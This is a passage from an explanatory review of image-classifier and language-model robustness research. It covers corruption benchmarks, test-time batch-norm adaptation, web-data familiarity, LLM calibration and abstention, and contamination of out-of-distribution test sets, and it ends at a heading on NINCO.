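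They trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6. Brightness was one of the three exceptions. Some operations resemble corruptions in ways that are not obvious. Solarising a picture, which inserts bright pixels, helps with impulse noise, and adding noise in square patches helps with frosted-glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels.

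### Corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and built ImageNet-C-bar from ten that lay far from ImageNet-C in their feature space, including sparkles, wave patterns and a checkerboard that blanks out parts of the picture. They chose the severities so that a ResNet-50 with standard training made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed.

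The table gives plain average error rates for ResNet-50s and how many points each method improved on ordinary training. Patch Gaussian adds noise to random squares of the picture.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Other artistic styles | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
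| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT (adversarial noise) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. A developer comparing only their ImageNet-C scores could not have predicted this difference.

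The new set is not simply harder. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as a different architecture or more training data. These models' errors did not rise consistently from the old set to the new one, and the changes ranged from −3.4 to +1.1 points.

But resemblance does not explain why training on pictures in other artistic styles lost two-thirds of its gain, since such pictures look nothing like any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this method helps mostly with fine-grained damage, which is rarer in their set. The average over the ten corruptions also depends heavily on which ones are included. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training.

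Mintun and colleagues recommend treating the augmentations as a training set and the corruptions as a test set. In those terms, ImageNet-C has a test set of 15 items, and researchers have tuned their methods against it for years. Mintun and colleagues want a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The four extra types that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 to serve as that set.

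### Adjusting to a corruption during the test

In the standard test, a classifier labels each corrupted picture without using other pictures that have the same corruption. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, argued that this is unrealistic for many systems. If dirt settles on a factory camera, every later picture shows the same dirt, and the classifier could use those pictures to adjust.

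They made the adjustment in the batch normalisation layers that many networks contain. Such a layer rescales each internal signal z:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Normally μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation over the training images. Corruption changes both, so the signals reach later layers on the wrong scale. Suppose a signal had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog changes these to 3 and 1. A value of 4 is now above average, but the layer still uses the training values and turns it into −0.5, as if it were below average. Using the new mean and standard deviation would give +1.

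Schneider and colleagues recomputed μ and σ from the corrupted images, which requires no labels and no retraining. A handful of images gives unreliable estimates, so they blended the training values (subscript s) with the new ones (subscript t):

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

They blended the variances in the same way. The number of corrupted images is n, and N controls how much weight the training values get. With N = 16 and n = 8, the training values get two-thirds of the weight.

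| Network | mCE without adjustment | mCE with 8 images | mCE with thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 65.0% | 62.2% |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 63.4% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6% | 48.4% | 45.4% |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment with AugMix | 44.5% | 40.7% | 38.0% |

Even a single image lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4%. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) similarly found that a small batch, such as 32 images, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%.

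None of this altered the networks' learned weights. Schneider and colleagues infer that the features a classifier relies on are often still present in a corrupted image, but on a different scale. They conclude that ImageNet-C understates the robustness many systems could achieve, and ask researchers to report scores with and without adjustment. Mintun and colleagues, by contrast, found that a good ImageNet-C score can overstate robustness to other corruptions.

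The argument holds only where the corruption persists. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, adjustment reduced the ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. An unadjusted score therefore better predicts how a model will do on the first foggy picture, or in a service that receives pictures from thousands of different phones. The adjusted figures also call for caution because the ImageNet images contain every class equally, unlike the view from a fixed camera, whose statistics would partly reflect what it is pointing at.

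The change in μ and σ also predicts how much accuracy a network has lost, so it can serve as a warning. Within one type of corruption, the estimates were off by one or two points on average, but by 5 to 15 when Schneider and colleagues fitted the estimate on one corruption and applied it to others in the same group.

### ImageNet-C scores after training on web images

Classifiers trained on very large web collections do well on ImageNet-C without any adjustment. Schneider and colleagues compared two copies of one ResNeXt-101 network, one trained only on ImageNet and one trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Adjustment lowered the ImageNet-only network's mCE from 66.6% to 56.7%, but the Instagram network's only from 51.7% to 51.6%. For a larger Instagram network, adjustment made the mCE slightly worse, raising it from 45.7% to 47.3%. These networks may have become robust in general,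 or they may have already seen many blurred and noisy pictures on Instagram.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* raised the same doubt in 2020 about its own test of paintings, toys and other renditions. Training on Instagram pictures cut a network's error on that test from 57.5% to 24.2%, but without access to those pictures, nobody could tell whether renditions were new to the network.

In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues reported that average accuracy on ImageNet-C across the vision models they tested stayed close to or above 60% even as the severity rose. The ordinary ResNet-50 of 2019 averaged 39%. Models can reach such a high score by means other than web data. The ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix had already reached 65.2% in 2020, or 70.3% with adjustment.

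Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web data. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression artifacts.

### The LAION-C benchmark

Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair. They then applied every distortion at five strengths to 273 images from each broad class, producing about 131,000 distorted images. They tested 58 vision models on these images, and the general-purpose systems GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of them.

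They compared the models with 19 people, who each labelled 600 pictures in a darkened laboratory, 11,400 trials in all. Each person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths, with the best figure for any model in the paper's main results:

| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best model |
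|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions and colour channels out of place | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short coloured strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with up to 1,000 shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
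| Stickers | Scatters up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest overall accuracy at 67.5%. The average person scored 47.0%, and taking the best person's score for each distortion gives 55.2%. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and a ResNet-50 19.9%. Li and colleagues call this a change of era because people had clearly outperformed models on distorted images a few years earlier.

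Each participant saw just two of the six distortions, so the "best person" in each row is the best of only about six students. The models' lead comes almost entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model are within five points.

The models do not seem to solve the task as people do. Li and colleagues measured whether models and people got the same pictures wrong, using

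$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a person is right on 60% of pictures and a model on 80%, chance alone gives 56% agreement. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.32. The measured values were no higher than about 0.45. At full strength the stickers cover about 92% of the object, so Li and colleagues think that successful models use what is left of the background. A model that recognises a boat by the water around it may fail on a boat in a car park.

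Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, got the opposite result with a different distortion. They laid a semi-transparent geometric mask over pictures from ten classes and asked six people to classify them with no time limit. The people averaged more than 93% accuracy at every opacity. At the highest opacity, even the best of the five models they compared mislabelled about 13% of the images that people got right. The lack of a time limit and the masks themselves may each explain some of the difference, but LAION-C alone doesn't show that models are better than people on unfamiliar images in general.

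### Whether harder means newer

Li and colleagues offer two measurements, besides their search, to show that LAION-C is less familiar to models than ImageNet-C. One is difficulty, since they reason that a test models struggle with is probably further from their training data than one they solve almost perfectly. On versions of both tests with the same 16 classes, the models' scores were clustered near the top on ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C.

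This inference is weak because Li and colleagues deliberately made LAION-C hard. Models did well on simple distortions in early trials, so the researchers chose more demanding ones. They then set the highest strength so that accuracy fell to chance for either people or a standard vision transformer. A picture with 92% of its object covered by stickers is hard to classify whether or not a model was trained on similar pictures. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their two sets for an ordinary network, but LAION-C has no such control.

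Their other measurement is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means μ and covariances Σ of two collections of image features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is better evidence because it does not depend on the models' errors. But the FID compares whole collections, and Mintun and colleagues had found that the distance between averages predicts errors poorly, because a model can learn to handle a corruption from a few similar training pictures. If one in a hundred LAION pictures were covered in stickers, a model would have seen four million of them, but the averages would hardly change. Stronger damage also tends to push features further away, so the FID may partly measure difficulty.

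The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment that Li and colleagues ran for another purpose. To check that the distorted pictures still held enough information to classify, they fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions:

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
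| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

(For shapes and stickers, the paper's overall figures conflict with its breakdown by strength, but both show gains.) Most of the pictures were therefore solvable, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest stickers and mosaics may not be. The gains also suggest that the model had not already learned to classify glitched pictures from the web. If it had, training on more of them would have helped little, but its accuracy rose from 47.1% to 93.4% at the highest strength. Its accuracy on undistorted pictures slipped from 99.8% to 99.2%, so it had not simply got better at sorting pictures into 16 classes. Running the same experiment with ImageNet-C's corruptions would show how much a web-trained model still has to learn about them.

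ImageNet-C scores are still somewhat informative even if web-trained models have seen the corruptions. Li and colleagues compared how 40 models, each with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, ranked on ImageNet-C and on LAION-C. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66, so about five in six pairs of models were in the same order on both benchmarks. Some of that agreement may be only because some models are better at everything.

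The amount of training data does not seem to explain robustness either. Zimmerli and colleagues measured how often 36 models changed a correct answer to a wrong one when an image was altered, averaged over six kinds of test that included ImageNet-C. Ten times more training data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 points lower. But larger models usually train on more data, and when they separated the two effects, ten times more data accounted for a drop of about half a point, and a model ten times larger for a drop of 12.5 points. DINOv2-G had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images, while models trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well. These results combine many kinds of alteration and consider only the number of training images, not their content, so they can't rule out that a modest number of blurred images makes a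 large difference on blur.

### Removing test-like images from CLIP's training data

A more direct test is to remove the familiar images from the training data and retrain the model. One research group did this in two studies of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and reached conclusions that at first seem to conflict.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether CLIP does well on benchmarks because LAION contains near-copies of the test images. There was reason to suspect it. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches with close matches in LAION, but only 35% of those without.

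For each test image, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the most similar picture in the ImageNet training set and removed every LAION picture that was closer to the test image. They then retrained CLIP on the remaining data, which were no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. Its accuracy fell on some benchmarks, but only slightly overall. They concluded that close matches could not explain most of CLIP's performance and that some other property of the data must be responsible.

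The 2023 method removed only pictures that resembled particular test images, but a drawing of a dog can also prepare a model for drawings of boats. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the pictures left by that method, or about 12 million, were still drawings, paintings or other renditions. To remove the whole style, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions. They set its threshold so that 98% of the pictures it accepted as photographs really were photographs. This gave them 57 million photographs.

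CLIP trained only on those photographs did much worse on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles comes from having trained on them, and called its out-of-distribution generalisation an illusion. The two results are compatible because CLIP needs examples of the style but not near-copies of the test images.

Both studies removed pictures for their content or style, not for being blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Their results make it plausible that part of web-trained models' ImageNet-C scores comes from damaged training pictures, but they don't measure how large that part is. Measuring it would require training on web pictures with all the damaged ones filtered out. That may be harder than filtering out drawings, because there is no clear boundary between a slightly blurred or compressed photograph and an ordinary one.

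## Experiments on language and vision-language models

A chatbot has no fixed list of classes, but it still uses a softmax to choose each word. A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, applies the softmax, adds one token to the text, and repeats. It therefore produces one softmax output for every token it writes, whereas the film-review classifiers of 2016 produced one per review.

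### Token probability on multiple-choice questions

On a multiple-choice question, a single token can carry the whole answer. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, told 14 chat models to reply with only a letter, then found that letter in each reply and recorded its probability. The models always wrote the likeliest token, so this probability is the MSP. The test used five public question sets and two phrasings of the instructions, about 600,000 prompts in all. The table shows eight of the models:

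| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% | not available |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | not available |

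More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models. Similarly, errors by the image classifiers of 2016 were easiest to detect when the classifiers made few of them. SOLAR and Mixtral were exceptions, answering more questions correctly than Llama 3 8B but with AUROCs about ten points lower.

Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. This matters when someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points and declining to answer scores zero. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it is worthwhile when

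$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a calibrated MSP, the threshold would be 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.67 for c = 2, with no need for labelled data. Plaut and colleagues instead picked each model's threshold using 20 questions with known answers. With c = 2, declining low-MSP questions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. With c = 1, GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.3 points, because it was right so often that declining also removed many correct answers.

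### The effect of post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of ordinary text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the two versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects:

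| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

Post-training made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. Gemma 3 4B's calibration error of 42.1% is almost the same as its error rate, as happens when a model gives nearly every answer a probability close to 100%.

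Most of the increase in calibration error came from post-training itself. Formatting the question as a conversation added only 2.7 points to the average error. The format mattered more when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model an answer and asked whether it was true. The probability of "true" averaged 15.8 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message.

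Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found the same concentration of probability on one option in most of the post-trained model families they tested, but not in Mistral's models. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, differed by developer. In gpt-oss and Magistral, nearly all the probability fell on one letter, while in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 it stayed spread out and calibration was as good as in the base models or better. The probability of each letter depends on everything the model has already written, so if the working ends by settling on B, the letter B is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the working was.

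Müller and colleagues conclude that such near-constant confidence is useless for judging individual answers. Their evidence does not establish this, because they assessed calibration and did not use AUROC as a criterion. As with image classifiers, badly calibrated scores can still rank answers well. Plaut and colleagues tested only post-trained models and still found useful rankings, so they argue that post-training distorts the information about errors without erasing it. However, their models date from 2023 and 2024 and could reply only with a letter, without written reasoning.

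### Free-text answers

A free-text answer has a probability for each token but no single number that plays the part of the MSP. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the exact wording s as a reply to the prompt x:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|s|} P(s_t \mid s_{<t}, x)$$

The product of the token probabilities falls as answers get longer. It also splits the probability of one answer among its phrasings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" each get only part of it, although both are right. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes the effect of length but can hide a single doubtful token. If a ten-token answer has nine tokens at 0.99 and a doubtful name at 0.5, the product is 0.46 but the geometric mean is 0.92. An answer with all ten tokens at 0.9 has a lower product, 0.35, and a lower geometric mean, 0.90, though none of its tokens is especially doubtful.

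*When are likely answers right?* reports that beam search, which looks for high-probability text, often finds answers that are more probable but less correct.

Another approach is to ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. If seven of ten replies give the same answer, the confidence is 70%. This estimates a probability over answers instead of wordings, which makes it the closest counterpart to the MSP. Müller and colleagues compared it with three alternatives on 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions: a percentage stated by the model, the probability the model assigned to "true" when judging its own answer, and a score built from token probabilities. Only agreement between answers was well calibrated. The method requires several full replies to each question, and it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

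*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why agreement works. Next-token training should produce calibrated probabilities over meanings if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The theory covers base models on in-distribution data, and it predicts that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can both break this calibration. But Müller and colleagues found good calibration in post-trained models that reasoned at length, so the theory does not fully explain when agreement can be trusted.

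### Questions that have no answer

Asking a language model a question that nobody could answer from the information given is roughly equivalent to giving a food classifier a selfie. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes the question "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which omits the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight or says that the dose depends on it.

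AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones to catch models that decline too often. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in solvable problems. The benchmark scores the model's written replies rather than its probabilities. A second language model judged whether the model had declined to give a definite answer in each reply, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

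The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines to answer. Across 20 models, recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable facts to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Average recall barely changed with size among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics, where the training improved accuracy on answerable questions. For one of the two models, s1.1, they varied the length of the reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with length, while abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. When a question lacked necessary facts, the models often invented them.

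The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but still fail to decline the unsolvable ones. The problem therefore seems to come partly from what training rewards. In the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. An instruction describing when to decline improved recall without causing many more needless refusals, so developers can recover some of the loss without retraining.

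All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show how often current models answer unanswerable questions. They do show that accuracy and abstention can move in opposite directions.

### Corrupted images and vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and reply in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models under 49 types of image change. Of these, 42 have three strengths and seven, such as turning the picture upside down, have only one, which gives 133 altered versions of each picture. The questions came from MMBench, which covers everyday visual perception and reasoning, and MMMU-Pro, which contains expert-level problems with ten options.

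In *VLM-RobustBench*, how distorted an image looked poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. Averaged over nine models, a strong change in brightness lowered accuracy on MMBench by 1.6 points, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The blur lowered accuracy more at its lowest setting than at its highest. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and from stretching parts of the image. The benchmark later expanded to 15 models, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini, and the conclusions stayed the same.

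Some of the drops in score may not be model failures. Turning the pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1, but the questions and expected answers stayed the same, even though either change can alter the correct answer to a question about an object's position or colour. ImageNet-C largely avoids this problem because corruptions such as blur don't change what object is in the picture.

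Vision-language models can also answer some questions without looking. Saxena and colleagues therefore removed the pictures and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. They use this difference to scale the effect of a corruption:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{no\ image}}}$$

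If a model scores 90% with clean pictures, 70% with corrupted ones and 40% with none, the corruption has removed 20 of the 50 points the pictures added, or 40%. Without this correction for the no-picture score, a model that ignored pictures would seem perfectly robust. On MMMU-Pro, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B scored slightly higher with corrupted pictures than with clean ones.

Whether more accurate models are also more robust depends on the measure and the question set. On MMBench, models ranked in nearly the same order by mCE as by clean accuracy. This is expected, because mCE counts all errors, including those not caused by corruption, and the average corruption lowered each model's accuracy by only about 2 to 3.5 points. The drops in accuracy were less closely related to clean accuracy, and on MMMU-Pro there was no clear relation.

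Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found the reverse pattern. They tested 13 models on 849 questions with 19 corruptions at five severities. Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate on clean images, at 66.7%, and lost the most accuracy under corruption, 11.5 points. Emu3-Chat was the least accurate, at 35.2%, and lost only 4.1 points. As in the comparison with AlexNet, the less accurate model had less accuracy to lose. The researchers kept only questions on which corruption changed the answers of three small models, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about ordinary use.

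Sui and colleagues recorded the probability of every option before and after corruption, which shows whether the errors caused by corruption came with a low MSP. Corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in 12% of cases, and their figures imply that the MSP on those wrong answers averaged at least 68%. Where the answer stayed right, the MSP fell by only about two points. Many of the new errors would therefore pass a moderate confidence threshold.

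*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) is a smaller study of models compressed to run on phones and other devices. It compared a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, stored at reduced precision, with the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM2. On 100 pictures that both models had originally got right, mild blur reduced each model's accuracy from 100% to 97%. A sample this small could easily miss a real difference between the two models. A full-precision Qwen model scored 97% both before and after the blur, which Erol reads as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive. But the compressed version started at 100% only because the pictures were chosen from those it had got right, and both versions scored 97% on the blurred pictures.

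On 2,000 questions about clean pictures, the compressed Qwen model's confidence averaged 99.9%, but its accuracy was 55.6%. On 2,000 captions, its confidence was again close to 100%, but 91% of the captions counted as correct under a lenient marking scheme, so its calibration error was only 8.7%. Its nearly constant confidence therefore looked badly calibrated on the first task and fairly well calibrated on the second. Erol also cites MMRobustBench, an earlier benchmark that applied 14 corruptions across seven tests and found only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy.

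### What counts as out-of-distribution

For an ImageNet classifier, a researcher can compare a test image with the 1,000 classes and the published training images. Neither comparison is possible for general-purpose models, because they can reply with any text and their developers often do not disclose the training data.

Without the training data, nobody can establish that an input is new. Earlier tests of web-trained image models had this problem with blur and noise, which may already have appeared in the training images. The problem is harder when outsiders cannot search the data. Post-training adds a second set of examples, so a question may be common in the pretraining text but absent from the post-training data. The theory of calibration over meanings applies only to in-distribution data, and users of a closed model cannot check whether their inputs meet that condition.

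The simple definition of semantic shift also no longer applies when a model can give open-ended replies, since a chatbot can correctly say that a selfie shows a person. Detectors based on CLIP restore a boundary by using the user's list of class names, but whether an image fits that list doesn't show whether the model has seen such images before.

AbstentionBench separates questions by whether they can be answered, which is also different from whether they are familiar. The question about the dog's medicine resembles many ordinary questions but has no definite answer. A newly written arithmetic problem may be easy to solve even if it appears nowhere in the training data.

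The benchmark's questions about recent events come closest to a test of unfamiliar information, because developers often publish the date at which a model's training data end. Kirichenko and colleagues treat a question as unanswerable if its correct answer has changed since that date. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to abstain less on these unanswerable ones. But the cutoff differs between models, so a question that is unanswerable for one may be routine for another trained six months later, and a system that can search the web may be able to answer it anyway.

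## Inspections of the images in out-of-distribution test sets

An OOD test set should contain no photographs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes if it is used with ImageNet. Researchers who checked the standard sets image by image found many such photographs.

### Known classes in the standard sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, counted an image as OOD only if it contained no object from the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets and ignored the unclear ones. In Places, a collection of scenes, 59.5% of the images contained an object from a known class. The share was 57.0% in Species (photographs of plants, animals and fungi), 41.6% in the harder half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) and 25.6% in Textures, a set of surface patterns.

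Categorical contamination occurs when a class in the OOD set overlaps with an ImageNet class. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has a "hay" class. Fungi, the largest group in Species, mostly coincide with ImageNet's "mushroom". Incidental contamination occurs when the OOD class is new but the image also contains an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky, a plate next to a table knife or a zebra among the "striped" textures.

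Comparing lists of class names cannot reveal incidental contamination, and it also misses some categorical contamination. Several OOD sets consist of classes from the full ImageNet-21K database that are not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. WordNet, the hierarchy behind both, does not connect "police dog" to any breed, although most of the police dogs in the pictures are German shepherds, which are an ImageNet class. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult OOD set requires checking the images by hand, because a program that could filter them would already have solved the problem the set is meant to test.

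### Why recognising a real object costs points

One example is a photograph of a flying fox, a large fruit bat, with oranges in the background. ImageNet has a class for oranges but none for flying foxes. The picture was tested on a vision transformer and a weaker ResNet-50. For both models, the threshold for accepting 95% of in-distribution images was a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 38%, and any image above it was accepted.

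The transformer recognised the oranges, so its MSP was above 38% and it accepted the picture. The benchmark counts that as an error. The ResNet-50 missed the oranges and classified the picture as "squirrel monkey", but its MSP was below 38%, so it flagged the picture. The benchmark counts that as correctly detecting an unknown object.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose 57% of the images in a test set show known classes, as in Species. A strong detector accepts 90% of those images and 10% of the truly new ones, while a weak detector accepts 50% and 40%. The reported FPR@95 is 0.57 × 90% + 0.43 × 10%, or 56%, for the strong detector and 46% for the weak one. The weak detector appears ten points better, although it misses four times as many unknown objects.

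Contamination also made progress since the 2016 baseline, MSP, look smaller than it was. With a vision transformer on Species, removing the contaminated images lowered FPR@95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, repeated the comparison with EVA-02, a stronger transformer. They ran 21 detectors on each full set and on the images left in Bitterwolf and colleagues' sample after cleaning. The last two columns give the FPR@95 of whichever detector did best:

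| OOD set | Images showing a known class | Full set | Cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB, easy half | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB, hard half | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
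| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The average FPR@95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, so nearly half of the apparent failures came from the test sets. OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark uses SSB and Textures, so its results understate how well detectors work.

Researchers continued to use contaminated test sets, including ImageNet-O. In 2025, Liang and colleagues tested their LogitGap score on ImageNet-O and two cleaned sets, and described the categories of all three as disjoint from ImageNet's.

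### NINCO, a hand-checked replacement

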